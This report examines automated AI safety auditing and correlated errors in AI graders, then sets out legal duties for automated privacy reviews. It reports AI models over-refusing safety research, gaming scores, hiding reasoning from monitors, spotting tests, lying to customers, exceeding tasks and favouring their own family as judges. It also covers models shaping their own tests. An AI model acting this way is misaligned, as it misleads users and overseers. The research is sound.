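Researchers can test an auditor by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the auditor notices. Anthropic did this in 2025 with three AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one of them held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%. Another agent wrote tests, and 88% of them measured what they were supposed to.

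A third agent searched for a model's hidden goal. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic writes that its agents uncovered one, but an unofficial summary, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, says the agent succeeded at this task only 13% of the time. These can both be true, since the agent may fail on most attempts and succeed on a few. At that rate, a company that ran the agent once would probably miss the hidden goal.

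A person and an auditing agent did better together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. The person and the agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. But the result covers only the easier case, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

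Anthropic says that in that experiment its staff couldn't tell some of the dangerous models from merely unreliable ones by their scores alone, so they had to read the transcripts. It has since released a larger test set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, partly because researchers still don't know which tools help an auditing agent most.

The audits can also produce results that the developer doesn't want. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on the automated audit, but reported that the later Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse overall. It also called a separate test of Mythos 5.1, on influence campaigns, inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. These disclosures show that Anthropic doesn't publish only good news, although outsiders can't tell what else it found.

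### When a model helps to build its own test

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested the model and to analyse the results, because its staff were short of time. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own assessment, and that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand.

Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. That reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence comes from tests that the model helped to repair, but Anthropic also had reports from staff who used the model and from outside testers. A model could also damage a test without bad intentions. For example, it might get rid of an error message by removing the check that produced it, and a tired engineer might approve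 the change.

Models also determine what people see. To review Opus 4.6's behaviour during training, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and then grade the summaries. If a summary left out a worrying sentence, the grader could not react to it. In another part of the audit, groups of twenty agents investigated the model, and a language model read their findings and proposed twenty new directions to investigate. Anthropic repeated this cycle about fifty times. Another Anthropic system card has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment".

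According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also uses automated monitoring to check for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, as it already did internally. But the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning is less likely to reveal incriminating information, and in some adversarial tests the monitors missed what it was doing. So a change in the model can make an unchanged monitor less reliable. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI won't accept a further decline unless it has new ways to verify the model's alignment.

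In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. If the ratings are too generous, the 26% is too high. The increase would still be informative if the same model rated both months in the same way.

Laboratories automate these tests partly to save time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other changes had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation can make it faster to run 2,400 conversations, but an outside tester who finds something strange still needs time to work out what it means.

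By 2026 critics were making the same complaint about Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that outside testers now get only days to do their work and that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. Claude models do perform much of the evaluation, but he understates the human supervision, since people wrote the audit's scenarios, read some of the transcripts and investigated surprising results.

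### AI agents that look for safety fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents repair models as well as test them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and revealing personal information. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research and proposing and testing training methods.

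The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test where 1 is perfect, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests per failure using the geometric mean, which is zero if any one of the values is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good overall score by improving a model on only some of the tests.

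For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. In most cases, it also reduced the failure in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its general abilities.

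A separate program scored each model the agents trained, and the operating system kept the agents from accessing the hidden test. A company could similarly keep a product team from seeing the cases used to check its AI reviewer.

The search for cheating was less independent, because the model that confirmed suspected cases was also Claude Opus 4.8. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best for a failure involved cheating. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitors caught, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

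In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 had used that kind of audit to choose the training data. If a company adjusts an AI reviewer until it passes an audit, passing it is no longer strong evidence that the reviewer is reliable, and the company needs a different audit.

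Chen and colleagues also caution that their method needs a test for each failure, so it can't fix a problem that nobody has measured. It might damage abilities they didn't test, since they checked only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The 28 participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, explains why success on such problems may not carry over to harder ones. Safety research includes vague tasks with no agreed way to check the answer. If AI agents make systematic errors on those tasks, the agents and their human supervisors may both miss them. The developer would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. This could happen even if no model tried to sabotage the research.

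Many product reviews resemble these vague tasks more than the ten failures. For example, no automatic test can settle whether the hypothetical messaging app should use location data to suggest contacts.

### Why two reviewers may miss the same risk

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of serious risks. If their errors are independent, the second will miss 20% of the risks that the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same risks, the second adds nothing and they still miss 20%. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*, the general formula is:

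share both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the second misses a risk the first missed | Risks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Two models that read the same project description are unlikely to make fully independent errors, and even a correlation of 0.25 between their errors doubles the number of missed risks.

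*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. The study compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random wrong answers.

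The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a value for ρ and doesn't measure how often both were wrong. It still points to a risk in comparing two reviews, because if both models wrongly rate a project as low-risk, their agreement will look like confirmation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. They started from an existing formula:

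similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent reviewers that each catch 80% of risks would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of risks. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. When both have the same miss rate, this equals ρ, so both reviewers would miss the same 12% of risks. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence.

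"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared the mistakes of 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If this trend continues, a second AI reviewer will catch a smaller share of the risks the first one misses, although each reviewer will also miss fewer risks.

AI judges also tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Similar models were often more accurate, which explained part of the correlation, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge, from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama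 model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct when another model gives it. It will also mark down a better model that answers the question correctly.

To test for favouritism, Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts for safety and told them that either Claude or another company's model had written the transcripts, though none of the models in the test had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were noticeably more lenient towards supposed Claude transcripts, while the label changed Opus 4.5's and Opus 4.6's scores by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The Opus results are reassuring about the effect of a label, but a grader that doesn't favour Claude could still miss the dangers that Claude misses, which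 this test didn't measure.

The studies of shared errors used exam questions and models that are now old, so their figures may not apply to risk reviews. Models can also differ a lot on some tasks, as Aryal and colleagues found when they had models look for contradictions in privacy policies. A company would therefore have to measure how often the models make the same errors on its own projects before it relied on a second model.

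### Using another developer's model

A company can hire a different developer's model as the second reviewer, which avoids favouritism towards a model's own family. Evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that this does less to reduce shared errors. In their first collection, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points, from 60% to 62%. Accuracy mattered more there, and two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. In the second collection, having the same developer added nearly seven points, and sharing the same architecture added almost eight more.

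The best second reviewer may therefore be a weaker model that makes different mistakes. In the example above, two strong reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 together miss 12% of risks. If the company replaced one of them with a model that misses 30% of risks but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the remaining reviewer's, the pair would miss just under 10%.

Anthropic used several developers' models as graders when it compared Opus 4.6 with its competitors. Claude, Gemini and GPT models each graded every transcript, and Anthropic averaged the three grades. Averaging reduces the influence of a biased grader, but it also weakens a warning that comes from only one grader. If one grader rates a transcript 9 out of 10 for danger and the other two rate it 1, the average is below 4. For a risk review, it would be safer to have a person read any transcript that even one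 grader rates as highly dangerous.

Developers can also test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with models they had already released, and Anthropic says OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models. The two companies had different tests, and each had a reason to look for flaws in the other's product. But to protect users before a launch, a company would have to give a competitor access to an unreleased model.

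### Human spot checks and outside evaluators

Human spot checks work best if they include transcripts the grader rated harmless. When Anthropic's staff read the transcripts with high misuse scores, they could confirm problems and weed out false alarms, but they could not find problems the grader had missed. Suppose the grader misses 24 bad transcripts among 2,400. A person who reads 100 of the 2,400, chosen at random, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 24.

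Outside evaluators can notice problems that a company's own staff have stopped noticing. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that earlier Claude models refused many legitimate requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's employees had reported only that they occasionally needed to reword a request. Anthropic reproduced the problem and worked on it. In its own tests, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14% with Opus 4.6, and in the institute's tests it fell to 26%.

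Another outsider, Andon Labs, was mainly testing how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending machine business, but it also reported that the model tried to fix prices with other players and lied to customers about refunds. According to Futurum Group, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even when its limits were explicit.

But outsiders need enough time and access. The institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6. It found no sabotage of safety research, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently outside a test. When the institute showed the model one real and one simulated conversation, the model identified the simulated one 80% of the time.

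Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety risks, first received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, less than two weeks before Anthropic published the system card. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo decided it couldn't learn much without further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants independent evaluators with "real authority". Apollo could decline to endorse the model, but it lacked the authority that would have helped here, which was the power to delay the release until it had finished. A voluntary arrangement can give an evaluator that power only if the company agrees to be bound by it.

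A product company could offer an outside specialist more than Apollo got. It could let her choose a random sample of projects its AI reviewers approved, read the designs and code under a confidentiality agreement, and delay a launch while she investigated.

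## Who is responsible for an automated review under the law?

Outside evaluators usually see only what a company agrees to show them. A law or a court settlement can give them a right to inspect the company's reviews, and can make somebody answerable for the result. Under all the rules below, the company is answerable, and sometimes a named executive is too. An AI reviewer has no legal standing, so a company can't pass responsibility to it.

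| Rules | Must a review happen before launch? | Must a person approve it? | Who can inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order on Meta (US) | Yes, for every new or modified product | Not each review, but executives certify the whole programme | An independent assessor, and the FTC on request |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, if the use of data poses a significant privacy risk | Yes | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
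| Online Safety Act (UK) | Yes, before a significant change | The Act has no such rule, but Ofcom expects names | Ofcom |
| GDPR (EU) | Yes, if a high risk is likely | No, but the company must ask its data protection officer for advice | Data protection authorities |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Yes, for critical changes to very large platforms | Not each review, but managers and compliance officers oversee the process | The European Commission, national regulators and auditors |

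### The FTC's order on Meta

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) sets out the terms of Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement and runs for at least 20 years. Before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users get sufficient notice. It must also record the outcome, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

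A project with a material privacy risk needs a longer document, called a Privacy Review Statement. Examples in the order include products for minors, products that involve health data, and material changes in how Meta uses personal information. If Meta owned the hypothetical messaging app, the contact feature would probably need one, because it uses location data in a new way. Meta would have to describe the data, the notice to users, the risks and the safeguards. It would also have to list other safeguards it knew about and explain why it did not adopt them. If the team had considered using address books instead of location data, it would have to explain why it did not use them.

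The order doesn't forbid automated decisions or require a person to carry out the review. The phrase "manual reviews" appears only in a clause requiring Meta to monitor outside apps that receive users' data, using both manual reviews and automated scans. Meta could argue that the FTC knew how to require human work and chose to do so only there. The order also requires Meta to adjust its programme to account for "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risks, which could include an AI reviewer.

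The FTC could reply that Meta has to assess the risks of each product, and that a questionnaire returning standard requirements doesn't do that. But the order doesn't define how thorough an assessment must be. A review of the contact feature that covered only the theft of the location log might satisfy the wording, even though it left out the risk from the violent former partner.

Every quarter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its designated compliance officers must certify that the programme as a whole complies with the order in all material respects. False certifications would expose them to civil and criminal penalties, according to a statement by the commission's majority, FTC (2019). One of the officers must be the chief privacy officer for product. Protti, who has promoted automation, held that post when the consulting firm Protiviti (2021) sent him its first assessment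 of the programme. If he is still a designated officer, he also certifies the programme's compliance.

The executives do not have to read individual reviews before they sign. They may rely on their own knowledge, statements from "knowledgeable personnel" who run the programme, and summaries and incident reports. An executive could therefore truthfully certify a programme even if no person had examined most of its projects, provided the programme met the order's other terms.

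The independent assessor provides a stronger check. Meta selects the assessor, but the FTC can reject the choice, and Meta can remove the assessor only if a committee of independent directors agrees. The assessor reports every two years on how well the programme works and must not rely mainly on what management says. Each quarter, the assessor receives all the Privacy Review Statements and a list of all privacy decisions.

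At 1,800 reviews a month, that list would contain about 5,400 decisions. Spending five minutes on each would take 450 hours, so the assessor will probably have to sample. The sample should include projects without a Privacy Review Statement, because there would be no Statement if software had wrongly decided that the contact feature posed no material risk.

Two record-keeping duties could help outsiders test Meta's claims about automation. Meta must keep, for five years, documents that call its compliance into question. These would probably include an internal audit that found wrongly approved projects. Meta must also keep its widely distributed statements about how it protects privacy and the material it relied on to make them. If Protti's public claim of "dramatically better outcomes" is such a statement, Meta should have the evidence on file, and the FTC can require Meta to produce it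 within 14 days.

### The dispute over who can change the order

In 2023 the FTC proposed stricter terms after an assessor reported deficiencies in Meta's programme. The terms would have barred Meta from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that the programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. An outsider could then have held up launches, a power Apollo Research lacked when it tested Claude Opus 4.6.

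Meta asked the federal court that had approved the settlement to stop the FTC, but the judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the agency's proceedings. The commission found that the FTC Act allowed it to reopen the order (FTC, 2024). In *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025), the D.C. Circuit appeals court then overturned the judge's ruling. It held that the detailed privacy terms were part of the lower court's own order, so the judge did have jurisdiction over them. It left him to decide whether the FTC could still change them.

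In April 2026, the US government argued that Meta knew when it settled that the FTC could modify its own orders, with a court reviewing the change afterwards, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening of FTC proceedings* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, Mathur-Ashton reported.

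The dispute affects how easily the government could respond to automated reviews. Under Meta's argument, the FTC would probably have to persuade the judge before it could require a person to approve every product for children. Under the government's argument, the FTC could change the order itself, and Meta could then appeal. Either way, Meta would still have to carry out the reviews already required of it.

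### State rules and the 2026 settlement

California comes closest to requiring human approval. Its risk assessment regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's consumer privacy act, apply to many companies, not just Meta. A company must complete an assessment before it starts using personal information in ways that pose a significant privacy risk, such as processing sensitive data like a person's precise location. If the use began before 2026 and continues, the company has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

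The assessment report must name the people who supplied the information and those who reviewed or approved the assessment, apart from lawyers giving legal advice. At least one of the reviewers or approvers must have the authority to take part in deciding whether the processing goes ahead, so an "instant decision" that nobody reviewed would not be enough for the contact feature. But the reviewer could be the product manager who wants to launch the feature, since the regulations don't require someone independent of the team.

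From 2028, companies must also send the state privacy agency summary information about their assessments, and an executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The agency or the attorney general can request the full reports, which the company must provide within 30 days.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of large developers of powerful AI models, starting in 2028. It therefore matters more for AI labs that use models to test other models than for an app company that automates its privacy reviews.

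A settlement between Meta and 29 state attorneys general, which a federal judge approved in August 2026, adds another outside examiner. According to the law firm Hunton, Meta and a committee of the states will select an independent auditor to evaluate the child safety measures Meta agreed to and to publish summaries of the findings. The settlement included no ruling on automated risk reviews.

### The Online Safety Act in the United Kingdom

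The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers safety more directly than the FTC order does. Companies must assess the risk that people will use their services for certain crimes, including stalking and controlling behaviour towards a partner. Services that children are likely to use need a separate assessment of the risks to children. A company must also assess any significant change to a service's design or operation before making it. The contact feature would probably count as a significant change, but the company makes that judgement first, so a sorting error could mean no assessment takes place.

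Each assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", a phrase that also appears in British workplace safety law. The Act does not explicitly require a person to write or approve it. In their June 2025 letter, the Molly Rose Foundation and its co-signatories asked Ofcom to say publicly that the largely automated assessments they objected to would not normally meet the standard. They also pointed out that companies must consider their own governance when assessing risks. A major change in how Meta assesses risk might therefore require a new assessment.

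Ofcom, the regulator, first responded by saying that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved a risk assessment must sign it, according to Figueiredo. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties record keeping template* has fields for who completed the assessment, who is responsible for it and who approved it. Naming these people makes it harder to submit an assessment that nobody will answer for, but a manager could sign one written by software, and the signature alone would not show how carefully she had read it.

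Ofcom reviewed 104 assessment records from companies, and 69 did not name the person responsible for online safety, according to the law firm Wiggin.

As far as is known, Ofcom has not since said publicly whether it accepts or rejects the signatories' proposed test. The test would be hard to apply. If a model drafts 20 pages and an expert adds one paragraph about violent former partners, most of the text is automated, but the expert may have made the most important contribution. A product manager could also write every word of an assessment and still produce a poor one.

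Molly Rose Foundation's *Meta's AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter about chatbots, suggests a different test. UK services had to complete their children's risk assessments by 24 July 2025. Some weeks later, Meta changed chatbot rules that it now said were a mistake. The foundation argued that a suitable and sufficient assessment would have identified the risks Meta was now rushing to address, and asked Ofcom to investigate. Ofcom could apply this test to any assessment, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. But regulators usually learn what an assessment missed only after something has gone wrong.

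Human-written assessments are not necessarily candid either. No social media platform had rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *The Online Safety Act* (2025). The foundation believes platforms systematically downplay their risks. This finding doesn't show how much of the assessment work the companies had automated.

Ofcom can examine the assessments, but the public usually can't. When someone requested Meta's children's assessments, Ofcom withheld them because the law restricts what it may disclose about a particular business. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) also states that companies must complete an assessment but have to submit it only if Ofcom formally asks. Taylor Wessing's *Record keeping and review requirements under the UK's Online Safety Act* describes a stricter rule, under which "Category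 1" services, a class meant for the largest platforms, must promptly send Ofcom their full records. The two accounts are compatible if Ofcom had not yet placed Meta's services in that category.

### Data protection law in the European Union

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before a company processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The contact feature would probably need one, because it tracks where a very large number of people go and infers whom they know.

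The company, as the "controller" of the data, is responsible for the assessment. The article doesn't prevent it from using software, and it allows a single assessment to cover several similar operations with similar high risks. That helps a company that wants to reuse earlier answers, but somebody has to decide which operations are similar. The contact feature is too different from live location sharing to be covered by the same assessment.

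If the company has a data protection officer, it must seek the officer's advice when it carries out the assessment. An instant decision on a high-risk project would therefore break the rule if the officer had no part in it. The company could try to comply by asking for general advice on a class of similar projects. That seems defensible for routine changes but much less so for a feature with a new purpose.

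The officer only advises, so the company can go ahead against the advice. If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. The GDPR also protects the officer's independence by barring the company from telling the officer how to do the job or dismissing the officer for doing it, and by requiring it to avoid conflicts of interest. An officer who wrote the AI reviewer's rules and then monitored its assessments would be checking their own work. This potential conflict is a reason to examine Meta's plan to merge the officer's team with others.

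Article 22 of the GDPR does not seem to forbid automated product reviews. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A product review decides whether a company may launch a feature, and isn't about any particular user.

In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's highest court took a broad view of what counts as an automated decision under Article 22. It held that a credit agency makes one when it automatically calculates a person's score and a lender relies heavily on that score. But the software in that case still assessed an identifiable person. Article 22 could apply to a product that automatically refuses loans, but it would not stop a company from using software to review that product before launch.

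### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties mostly don't cover purely private messaging, but they would apply if a social network of that size adopted the contact feature. Article 34 would require the network to assess serious risks from its service every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The listed risks include gender-based violence and harm to minors, so an assessment that considered only data theft would be incomplete.

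No provision requires a person to decide on each new function. But the platform must have a compliance department, independent of its operations, whose qualified officers make sure the company identifies and reports the risks. Its management body must approve its risk strategies and review them at least once a year. Under this system, a company could probably let software handle minor changes, as long as people supervised the software and critical changes received a proper assessment.

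An independent auditor must examine the platform's compliance every year. The platform must keep the documents behind its risk assessments for at least three years and give them to the European Commission or the national regulator on request. Regulators can also ask the platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. The platform must publish a report on the assessment and the audit, but it may remove confidential information.

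heise online's *Internal documents* attributes Meta's decision to leave EU reviews with its Irish headquarters to stricter European rules such as the Digital Services Act. Those rules do give the Irish office more to document and defend, but they don't forbid it to automate.

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this duty will probably not apply to most internal review tools. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These systems include certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components in regulated products such as machinery. Reviewing a software company's product plans is not on the list. The duty could apply if the company also used the tool to evaluate the engineers who submitted the plans, because monitoring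 and evaluating workers is a listed use.

Even then, the duty would not apply immediately. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Article 27 of the AI Act suggests that EU lawmakers accept some automation of risk assessments. It requires certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, it also instructed the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for these assessments, "including through an automated tool". This supports automated help with the paperwork but does not settle whether software may approve the assessment.

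Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks. It does not prohibit a developer from using one model to test another.

### What a record of an automated approval must contain

Suppose the contact feature launches after an automated approval, and 18 months later a woman reports that it showed her new account to her former partner. A regulator can't tell from a record reading "approved, requirements 4, 9 and 17" why nobody stopped the launch. Section 23 of the Online Safety Act, in *Part 3 Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, sets a better standard by requiring a company to record every aspect of a risk assessment, including how it carried out the assessment.

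The regulator would need at least the following for an automated approval. The last column gives the closest duty in the rules above, though that duty often covers only part of what is needed.

| What the company should keep | What a regulator could check | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the project description and questionnaire, with author and time | Whether "precise location" became "existing signals" after an unwelcome answer | California: names of the people who supplied information |
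| The code version and a record of the data it read | Whether the description was true | GDPR: a description of the processing |
| The rules, model version, instructions and any earlier reviews the system retrieved | Whether the system received the relevant question and facts | Online Safety Act: how the company carried out the assessment |
| The full output and the sorting decision | Which risks the system named and why no expert received the case | FTC order: the review's outcome and safeguards |
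| Safeguards the team rejected, with reasons | Whether the team knew of a safer design | FTC order, for material risks |
| Who reviewed or approved the project, what they saw and what they changed | Whether anybody examined this case | California and Ofcom: names |
| Tests of each requirement and later changes to the feature | Whether users received the product that the review approved | GDPR: a fresh look when the risk changes |

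The company has to save the model's inputs and output at the time of the decision. Running the review again later may produce a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by then. Asking a model to explain the old decision cannot replace these records, because the explanation might be plausible without describing what led to the approval.

A company should keep the record of an automated review for as long as the feature is in use. The FTC order requires Meta to keep such records for five years, so Meta could delete the record of a 2026 approval in 2031 even if the feature was still running. California instead requires a company to keep an assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is later.

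The company should also keep records of proposals that never launched. The FTC order only requires Meta to describe reviewed products that it went on to introduce. Without records of refused and withdrawn proposals, a regulator can't tell whether the AI reviewer has ever turned a project down, or how many times a team reworded its description before the system approved it.
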